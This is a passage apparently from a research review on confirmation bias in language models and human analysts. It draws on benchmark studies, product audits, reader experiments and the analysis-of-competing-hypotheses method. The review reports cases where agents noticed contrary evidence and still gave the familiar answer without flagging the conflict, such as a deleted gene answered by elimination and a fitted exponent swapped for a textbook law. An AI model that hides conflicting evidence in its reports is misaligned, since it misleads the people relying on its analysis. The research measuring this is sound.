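The clearest evidence that models hold on to an answer comes from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a program that generates logic puzzles with invented words. A puzzle might state that atools normally glow and that a certain object is an atool, so the model should conclude that the object glows. The puzzle then adds facts one at a time, some of which support the conclusion while others defeat it, for instance by introducing an exception. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown.

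Sadhu and colleagues took cases where a model's previous answer was yes and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. On puzzles about general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of defeating facts, and the gap between the two accuracies was 0.94 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The gap was 0.67 for GPT-5-mini, 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.09 for Gemma 4 31B. Prior knowledge can't explain these gaps, because the puzzles are about invented things such as "atools".

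Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, can run with or without extended thinking, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The gap was 0.67 without extended thinking and 0.01 with it, which suggests that the tendency isn't permanently built into the model.

Some models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion but still kept it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of defeating facts as weakening but answered only 20% of the matching yes-or-no questions correctly. This recognition can depend on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking for the answer, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the effect fell from 97% to 26%.

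The measure Sadhu and colleagues use can't show whether this is confirmation bias, as they call it, or a simpler habit. A model that always answered yes would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, giving it the largest possible gap. GPT-5-mini's gap was 0.67 on rules and exceptions but 0.00 on puzzles about categories that inherit properties from larger categories, a difference that a general reluctance to revise would not predict. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, so extended thinking does not reliably eliminate the gap.

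A first answer can also affect which evidence a model asks for. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find out what it was. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. The actual rule is that the numbers increase, so 1-5-20 fits too, but people can only discover that their guess is too narrow by trying a triple that breaks it. Of Wason's 29 participants, the six who got the rule right on their first announcement had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their suspected rule for every one that followed it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

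*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on similar puzzles, counting the same Qwen3 model with and without extended thinking as two. The others included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2024 or 2025. Every model favoured triples that fitted its current guess, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules.

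The researchers tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. For "think in opposites", they told the model to take one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. For "dual goal", they asked it to find two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED, so a failed test of one rule counted as an example of the other. Together, the remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those averages are in line with the results for the six models that reason at length before answering. For the other five, thinking in opposites raised success from about 19% to 25%, and the dual goal lowered it to 13%.

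These remedies may work partly by means other than reducing bias. Extended thinking made all three Qwen3 models much more successful but also made them propose fewer rule-breaking triples. A triple that fits the current guess can also be a good test if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The benefit of instructing models to think in opposites carried over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on responses it had produced under that instruction, and the share of competition mathematics problems it solved within six attempts rose from 33% to 60%. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant gain.

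### Prior knowledge against the data

Using invented words and organisms keeps prior knowledge out of an experiment. The AI assistants that analysts use have a lot of prior knowledge, and Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested what happens when it conflicts with the data. They used much newer models than the other studies did, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6.

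Their main test has 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a data file. The researchers made altered copies of every file. In one copy they withdrew the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In another they reversed it, so that the data supported a different option. They then ran the same agent on each copy and calculated its evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of cases that meet three conditions:

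- the agent answers correctly with the original data
- it changes its answer, or reports that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is missing
- it switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way

An agent that recalls the answer from training can meet the first condition but not all three. The table gives percentages for the five models, each run in its maker's coding agent.

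| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Averaged over the three Claude models, accuracy was 95% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The two models that answered every question correctly had the lowest evidence-grounded scores, while Haiku 4.5, the least accurate, had the highest. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where evidence was missing and it changed its answer without explaining why. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to report the missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

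In one run, the researchers had deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The agent noticed the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1 because it was the only option left. The multiple-choice format encourages this, because an agent can reach the expected answer by elimination. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents' credit for giving the old answer after evidence was withdrawn fell by more than half. The option did not help when evidence was reversed, where the data do support an answer.

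To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The data still supported the same answers. Accuracy with the data barely changed, but accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. The Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real gene names. Evidently they could analyse the data all along, and recognising the genes had interfered. The codes also removed other useful cues, so prior knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

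Sticking with prior knowledge is sometimes correct. If a biologist is 99% sure that a gene marks a certain cell type, and a dataset favours a different type by 20 to 1, the odds still favour the textbook answer by about 5 to 1, and the biologist should suspect a labelling error. But the biologist should also report the conflict, and most of the agents that kept the old answer never did. Reasonable suspicion also doesn't explain much of the result, because agents followed a reversal only 67% of the time when it looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, compared with 61% overall.

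*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), a smaller study, describes a Claude Code agent whose own analysis contradicted its answer. Chauhan gave the agent observations from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of the familiar 2. In another, drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in proportion to speed. The agent had to report the law, and a program checked whether that law predicted new observations and whether it was the true law.

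In 20 trials with altered laws, the agent predicted well in 8 and recovered the law in 5. In one drag trial, it fitted an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true value, but then reported the familiar law, saying it was simpler. The familiar law predicted well enough to pass, so testing predictions alone would have missed the error. With gravity, however, the agent recovered the altered law in four of five trials, once by noticing that the orbit slowly rotated in a way that ordinary gravity doesn't allow.

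Only 22 of the study's 60 planned trials had been graded, and just two of those used unaltered laws of physics. With so few trials for comparison, the failures could reflect the difficulty of the puzzles as much as reliance on familiar physics, and Chauhan makes no claim about the cause.

### Questions that imply an answer

The person asking can also introduce a favoured hypothesis through the wording of a question. Someone who asks which health risks of MSG scientists have proven is assuming that it is harmful, whereas someone who asks "Has MSG been scientifically proven to be harmful to humans in small doses?" is not. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, had a model reword benchmark questions to slant them in this way and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. These small models from 2024 are far weaker than anything an analyst is likely to use today.

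On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 64% with the original wording to 52% with a negative slant. Llama answered 43–52% of the questions correctly under each of three wordings, but only 4% correctly under all three. If its results under each wording had been independent, it would have got about 11% right under all three, so the slant often turned a right answer into a wrong one. On two other benchmarks, the slant changed average accuracy by less than four percentage points. Leading questions seem to do the most harm when a popular wrong answer already exists.

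Having several copies of a model debate the question did not help. The share of TruthfulQA questions that Mistral got right under all three wordings fell from 30% to 12%, perhaps because copies of one model make the same mistakes. Kim and Torr's own remedy changes the model's internal activity. They measure how that activity differs between questions with opposite slants, shift it by various amounts in either direction along that difference, and blend the resulting outputs. Mistral's accuracy on negatively slanted questions rose from 52% to 79%. Accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 64% to 74%, so part of the gain was unrelated to slant. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have, but they can word the question neutrally instead.

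The models in this experiment answered from memory, without documents. The experiment shows that a question can shift a model's answer towards the asker's view, but it doesn't measure how much documents would reduce that shift.

### Weighing the three explanations

Attachment to a first answer is the explanation with the weakest support. The large gaps in *DERELAB* fit it, but they also fit a habit of repeating "yes". The table from Gogleva and colleagues offers a more direct test. Nearly all the logs came from Opus 4.6's own sessions, so when Opus 4.6 diagnosed faults from the logs, it was mostly reading its own investigations without having committed to an answer during them. If attachment were the main problem, this fresh reading should have helped, but accuracy was 58% both when Opus 4.6 investigated and when it read the logs. The test covered only 43 organisms and tightly limited the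 length of the answer, so it doesn't rule attachment out, but it makes attachment an unlikely main cause on that task.

The evidence for prior knowledge as the explanation is stronger, because Zhang and Li changed only the names, not the evidence, and the models' behaviour changed. They also tested the models closest to those in current use, though none of these studies includes the newest generation, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem may persist as models improve, since a more knowledgeable model has more answers to recall, and Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

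The explanation that models fail to derive predictions also has experimental support, since giving them the predictions nearly eliminated the errors. It can't account for Zhang and Li's results, where it is trivial to predict that a gene marking a cell type should be most active in that type. Prior knowledge seems to interfere when the data are easy to read but the answer is familiar, while failure to derive predictions seems to matter when working out what a hypothesis implies takes several steps. Better reasoning may well reduce the second problem, and the seven models that Gogleva and colleagues tested are at least a generation behind current ones.

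Only one of these explanations inherently involves treating supporting and contrary evidence differently. A model that can't derive predictions should misread both kinds alike. But it still has to answer, and if it falls back on the familiar hypothesis or the one in the user's question, most of the evidence it leaves unused will be evidence against that hypothesis. No study here tests this combination directly. In the border file, the model would read about the blood, fail to work out why an army would want it, and report an exercise because exercises are common and the analyst asked about one.

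Hiding names helps when the problem is prior knowledge, but an analyst can seldom hide which country's troops are at the border. When the problem is a failure to derive predictions, the obvious remedy is to make the model write down what each hypothesis predicts before it interprets the evidence, much as analysts do in the analysis of competing hypotheses. This may help less than it did in the probes, where the predictions came from the simulator and were correct, because an assistant would have to write its own, which might be wrong.

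## Audits of products in use and studies of the people who read them

Users of a commercial assistant see only the finished answer, which reflects the combined effect of any evidence lost during searching, summarising and reasoning. Outside auditors can compare the answer with the sources it cites, but they usually can't tell which searches the product ran or which pages it discarded.

### One-sided answers in DeepTRACE

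*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine search and research products with 303 questions each. Of these, 168 were about public controversies and came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues. Their wording could imply an answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 were research questions from specialists, which the auditors left out when they measured one-sidedness.

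GPT-5 split each answer into single statements and marked the ones relevant to the question. On the controversies, it also labelled each statement as pro, con or neutral relative to the view the question implied. In the fossil fuel example, a statement about the high cost of storing solar power would be pro, and one about falling battery prices would be con. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one pro and one con statement. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if GPT-5 gave its tone the top score on a five-point confidence scale.

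The table gives percentages for five research agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, as of 27 August 2025. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the cited statement.

| Product | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements without support in any listed source | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
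| You.com deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, and over 90% of its answers sounded very confident. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5's web search fell below that range. They also give Gemini's figure as 40.3% in the text, ten points lower than in their table.

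The test for one-sidedness is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. An answer with forty pro statements and one con statement passes, while an answer made up entirely of neutral statements fails because it has neither kind. This strictness may explain part of Copilot's score, since only 13.2% of its statements were relevant to the question. An answer with about five relevant statements has few chances to include both sides.

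A user who asks why something can't work is requesting reasons on one side, so a one-sided answer is partly what they asked for. This is still a problem for analysts, because their questions often contain the hypothesis they favour. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report one example in which GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers to both the pro and the con wording of the same debate. They don't say how often this happens, but if it happens regularly, each user misses the evidence against their own view.

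The audit can't establish selective loss, because it doesn't compare the answers with the evidence that was available on each side. A one-sided answer might come from a one-sided search, from a summary that left out one side of what a balanced search found, or from a subject on which nearly all the good evidence supports one side.

Some of the audit's other measurements are questionable. GPT-5 also judged whether sources supported statements, and its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators in 100 checks. The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations per report. But only about seven statements per report were relevant, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, there was about one supported relevant statement for every six reports,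 so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to irrelevant statements.

### Later audits

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in this audit. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google now uses Gemini 4. No public audit appears to have repeated the one-sidedness test on the newer products.

Later audits mostly examine citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests whether cited web addresses exist. It also describes two evaluations by other researchers. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These evaluations differ too much in method to show whether products are improving.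 *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looks for AI-written pages among the sources that four generative search engines cite.

None of these checks would show that an answer about the border file had left out the blood delivery, and neither would the sentence-by-sentence checks on summaries.

### How summaries change readers' judgements

The experiments on company filings used language models in place of human readers. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested people as well as models. Across five families of models, summaries differed in sentiment from their source in 26.42% of cases and favoured its opening in 10.12%. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

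An earlier version of the study, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down these changes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open models, all now obsolete. The models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini classified each text as positive, neutral or negative. Complete reversals occurred in at most 4% of summaries. On the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6–7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. Changes from negative to neutral occurred in 3–7%.

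Alessa and colleagues conclude that models tend to play down praise in product reviews, but the percentages don't establish this, because they are shares of all the reviews. For example, if 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 100 were negative, summaries that turned 70 positive and 40 negative reviews neutral would have lost 10% of the praise and 40% of the criticism. Losing more of the criticism would also fit the increase in purchases, although people might find a smoothly written summary more persuasive than a rambling review.

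Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 American participants considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They read the product description, then an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in either order. After each step they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it. Some summaries agreed with the reviews and others contradicted them. The researchers made the contradictory summaries by reversing the judgements in real Amazon summaries while keeping the sentence structure.

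Whatever participants read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to Wang and colleagues' prediction. Negative summaries moved opinions more than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

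This suggests that reading the originals can undo some of the damage from a bad summary. But the participants had no prior view to defend, and Wang and colleagues gave everyone the reviews, whereas in ordinary use people have to decide to open the sources. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested summaries of the top five results in a search engine for social scientists. People who had the summaries clicked on slightly fewer results and reworded their queries slightly less often, though the sample was too small to detect modest effects reliably. A drop in rewording could matter as much as a drop in clicks, because an analyst may need a different query to find contrary evidence.

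Summaries can also exaggerate disagreement. Wang and colleagues cite Govers and colleagues, who found that AI summaries of polarised online discussions led readers to think opinion was evenly balanced. An analyst given such a summary might take a weak objection too seriously.

### Whether readers notice what is missing

Readers might compensate for a summary's omissions if they could spot them. *CARE* (2026) tested how well three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, could do so. They compared a patient's source notes with a model's summary, marked important sentences that the summary had left out, and found only 50.4% of the omissions. An analyst without their training who skimmed the summary alone, and had not been told to look for gaps, would presumably notice far fewer.

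When a program flagged possible omissions, coverage rose to 79.0%. Most of that increase came from the flags themselves. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. They marked only about half of the sentences the program had flagged. An analyst could likewise see a warning about the blood delivery and decide it wasn't important.

The layout of the source documents may help readers notice what a summary omits. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the US Department of Defense, replaces the usual list of documents with a two-dimensional canvas. One layout orders documents by how closely they match the summary's sentences. The other groups similar documents and places each summary sentence beside the documents that support it, so an omitted topic appears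 as a cluster with no sentences nearby. In the paper's example, the summary covers global infrastructure but omits a group of articles on dark matter and scramjets.

Readers were more accurate overall with either layout than with a list, and the gains were clearest in finding relevant documents. The layout based on the summary's sentences performed best overall, but it might be the worse choice for finding an omission because it puts documents with no counterpart in the summary at the far end of the canvas. The layout based on similarity would reveal a neglected cluster, but the single report of the blood delivery wouldn't form one.

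A second model's explanation seems to be a poor substitute for the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Some had the full reference text, some had passages that a search tool retrieved from it, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. People with the passages judged about as well as people with the full text, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. This problem was worse for long answers, which analysts' questions tend to need.

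Whether a model omits more than a person depends on the product and the setting. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4's summaries of simulated primary care records were less likely than clinicians' summaries to omit important information. By contrast, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* examined a tool built into a Dutch hospital's records system and found its summaries less complete than the physicians'. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Neither study reports separately on omissions of evidence against the working diagnosis.

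### Doctors who saw a model's answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and its cited sources from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

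Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsideration alone may account for some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

Most of the harm occurred when physicians found a citation convincing. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. A citation can show that some evidence favours an answer, but not that the evidence against it is weak, and physicians saw only the sources CORA cited.

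The difference is large even for so few decisions, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because doctors who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. The study also can't show whether doctors would open the sources on their own, because it showed them each source and required them to rate it.

Other medical studies had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's report before a consultation. The researchers trained a program to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without a report, and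 it did little better than chance. They reasonably take this as evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, though the test could easily miss a few cases in which a physician dropped a correct diagnosis because of the report.

In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians often reviewed charts faster with summaries that linked each detail to its source, and were no less accurate. The model built these summaries from a fixed list of items relevant to heart failure. That should keep it from omitting items on the list, but the list may not include signs of other illnesses.

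### Financial analysts with more evidence than they could use

The best evidence from working analysts suggests that assistants do not suppress disconfirming evidence. In December 2023 FactSet, a financial data company, added a generative AI tool called Mercury to its platform. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied reports that American stock analysts published between January 2022 and October 2024. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how reports that relied on other platforms changed.

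After Mercury became available, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more information sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. Their positive and negative signals also agreed less with one another. If the tool had been hiding contrary evidence from analysts, the signals should have become more uniform.

The analysts' earnings forecasts nevertheless became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among those who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. When Xue and colleagues gave the same information to a random forest, a conventional machine learning program, its forecasts did not get worse. They conclude that the information was sound and that overloaded analysts had trouble processing it.

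This would be a failure to weigh evidence that had survived every earlier step, much like the failure of the officials who knew about Curveball's wall. It also suggests that only adding contrary evidence to the output has limits, since a busy analyst may not be able to use it.

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used Mercury. Reports from other platforms showed no similar shift, so a general trend towards AI is an unlikely explanation. Still, Mercury mainly helps analysts find and display data, and an assistant that condenses a file into a page might have the opposite effect on mixed signals. The study also doesn't show whether the additional signals included the most important ones.

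### What intelligence practitioners say

Intelligence services have published forecasts and opinions about assistants, but not measurements of what the assistants leave out. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the CIA's deputy director says analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI. The article lists basic questions that are still open, such as how much confidence to place in a machine-generated insight.

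The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published two essays on the subject in September 2026. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward fast, easy-to-read work, and that this gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or withhold judgment. He describes these pressures as "structural rather than intentional" and thinks they rarely cause an immediate error, so a service that waited for visible mistakes would notice the pressures late.

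The other essay, by Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. An analyst who has an afternoon to read thousands of documents delegates to an assistant in much the same way, but can open any of the documents, which a policymaker often can't.

In an earlier essay, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. She adds that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Yarhi-Milo similarly warns that leaders may get their own assumptions back, presented as objective analysis. The one-sided answers in *DeepTRACE* make that plausible, but she describes it as a risk, not a measured finding.

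*Trust but Verify*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary language model use in more than its stakes, and it proposes design principles for where they differ. It also describes a system the student built to monitor posts on X and analyse geopolitical events in real time. The system had trouble with producing analysis and with adversarial content, meaning material designed to mislead it. These problems arose in a prototype, outside any intelligence service.

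Similar warnings exist about police work. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) argues that an omission by a language model could weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one, and could affect a defence lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty. One of its examples is a safeguard that removes a witness's profanity from a transcript or summary. The paper doesn't estimate how often such omissions occur.

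No public study appears to measure selective loss inside an intelligence service. A service may have done so privately. *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), a CIA journal, notes that its complete issues may remain classified. Public research on how analysts oversee these tools is also thin. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, says human oversight is the part of responsible systems that is most often proposed and least often evaluated. It cites a design with carefully placed checkpoints for human review, but the developers never tested whether analysts caught the system's errors at those checkpoints.

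Recruiting analysts is difficult but possible. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) recruited 32 intelligence analysts through a laboratory at North Carolina State University and collected 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated. A similar group could read summaries of a file like the one on the border, some that mention the blood delivery and some that omit it.

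## The competing-hypotheses matrix and its trials on human analysts

Long before intelligence services had language models, they had a written method for countering the neglect of contrary evidence, called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer developed it for analysts working on especially difficult problems. According to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, he spent 24 years as an operations officer before turning to analytic methods in 1975. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, still describes his work as widely influential. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, note that American and British government handbooks teach ACH, although few researchers have tested it.

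### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out the procedure:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that should have appeared but has not.
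3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. Take one item at a time and mark it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under every hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where the matrix suggests it, then move items with no diagnostic value to a separate list.
5. Read down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
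6. Go back to the few items that decide the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why the analyst rejected the losers.
8. Name in advance the future events that would change the conclusion.

The procedure is meant to prevent satisficing, a form of premature closure in which the analyst accepts the first answer that seems good enough. Few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and compare each new report with all of them, so the matrix records the comparisons. Filling it in row by row also stops the analyst from collecting support for a favourite hypothesis before looking at the others. In the last step, the analyst states what would count as a surprise, which makes later excuses harder.

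Heuer also separates hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that merely lack support. In 1998 US agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then it did. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts list a concealed test as a hypothesis and ask whether they could expect to see any sign of one. He made this argument after the event, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show that the method would have worked.

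### Counting the evidence against each hypothesis

Here is the matrix for the border file, where nine weak reports suggest an exercise and a delivery of blood suggests an attack:

| Evidence | A: exercise | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine reports, such as televised rehearsals | Consistent | Consistent |
| Blood delivered to field hospitals | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Number of inconsistent items | 1 | 0 |

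The matrix's count favours B. An analyst who tallied the reports leaning each way would have nine for A and one for B, and would probably choose A. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of about 80%, so in this case the matrix gives a better answer than the tally.

Heuer defends the rule by arguing that supporting evidence never proves a hypothesis, because the same evidence may fit its rivals, while a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. This is right if "inconsistent" means that the hypothesis gives an observed event a probability of zero, because the hypothesis must then be false, however much else it explains. But evidence in intelligence work is rarely so decisive. The blood delivery had a 2% chance of happening during an exercise, and the report of it could also be false.

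When items are improbable but not impossible, the count agrees with Bayes' rule only under special conditions. Suppose that every inconsistent item divides a hypothesis's odds by the same number, k, that all the items are independent, and that consistent items make no difference at all. Then:

odds of A against B = starting odds × k^(items against B − items against A)

If the starting odds are even, the hypothesis with fewer inconsistent items is always more probable. If any of these conditions fails, relying on the count can lead an analyst to choose the wrong hypothesis.

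### Where the count departs from Bayes' rule

The matrix has no place for the starting odds. Armies hold exercises far more often than they invade, so an analyst might reasonably begin at 20 to 1 in favour of A. The nine weak reports multiply those odds by 5.16 and the blood delivery divides them by 20, which leaves A ahead by about 5 to 1, or 84%. The matrix looks exactly as it did before, and the count still favours B. (A commander might prepare for an attack anyway, because being caught unready would be so costly. But that is a reason to act on a small probability, not a reason to call it a large one.)

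A strict analyst would also discard weak evidence at step 4. That would remove all nine reports, because each is consistent with both hypotheses, but together they favour A by about 5 to 1. Without them, an analyst who started at even odds would put A at 5% instead of 20%, and one who started at 20 to 1 in favour of A would put it at 50% instead of 84%.

The same rule can hide evidence against the leading hypothesis, even though ACH is supposed to protect such evidence. If a report would appear half the time under the leading hypothesis and nine times in ten under its rival, most people would call it consistent with both. Five independent reports like that favour the rival by about 19 to 1, nearly as much as the blood delivery, but the matrix would record no marks against the leading hypothesis.

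A vague hypothesis does well for a similar reason. Suppose we add hypothesis C, that the army is hiding its real purpose, and that each of the ten reports has a 30% chance under C. No report is unlikely enough to count as inconsistent, so C ties with B at zero inconsistencies. But nine of the reports had a 50% chance under B and the blood delivery had a 40% chance, so the ten reports together are about 130 times as likely under B as under C. Explanations that involve deception are especially hard to contradict. The analysts who read Iraq's statements about its aluminium tubes as a cover story could have filled in a matrix without marking those statements as inconsistent with the centrifuge theory.

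Dependent evidence distorts the count only when it contradicts a hypothesis. The count ignores support, so nine copies of a press release that supports a hypothesis don't change the total. But if three agencies repeat one informant's story about the blood, A may get three marks against it instead of one. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites an experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made this error worse.

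Coarse ratings can also make the ranking depend on how an analyst uses the scale. Later versions of ACH rate evidence from −2 to +2 in whole steps and add up only the negative scores. Suppose two items count strongly against A and three count mildly against B. An analyst who marks strong items −2 and mild ones −1 gets −4 for A and −3 for B, so B ranks first. A colleague who agrees about every item but saves −2 for outright contradictions marks all five −1, which gives −2 for A and −3 for B and puts A first.

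Heuer anticipated some of these criticisms. He called the count a "rough ranking", told analysts to weigh the items themselves, and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision". He also suggested that analysts could replace the marks with the probability of each item if each hypothesis were true. With those probabilities and the starting odds, an analyst can apply Bayes' rule. The criticisms therefore apply most strongly to the later scoring rule and to anyone who treats the total as an answer.

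### Laboratory evidence that analysts discount contrary items

ACH can correct confirmation bias only in analysts who have it. Most laboratory studies of the bias used students and a few clues, but a 1989 experiment used Army intelligence analysts. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment, in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of analysts which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

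The analysts' confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen, even though the evidence was too balanced to justify it. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting reports and sometimes dismissed them as neutral or as deliberate deception.

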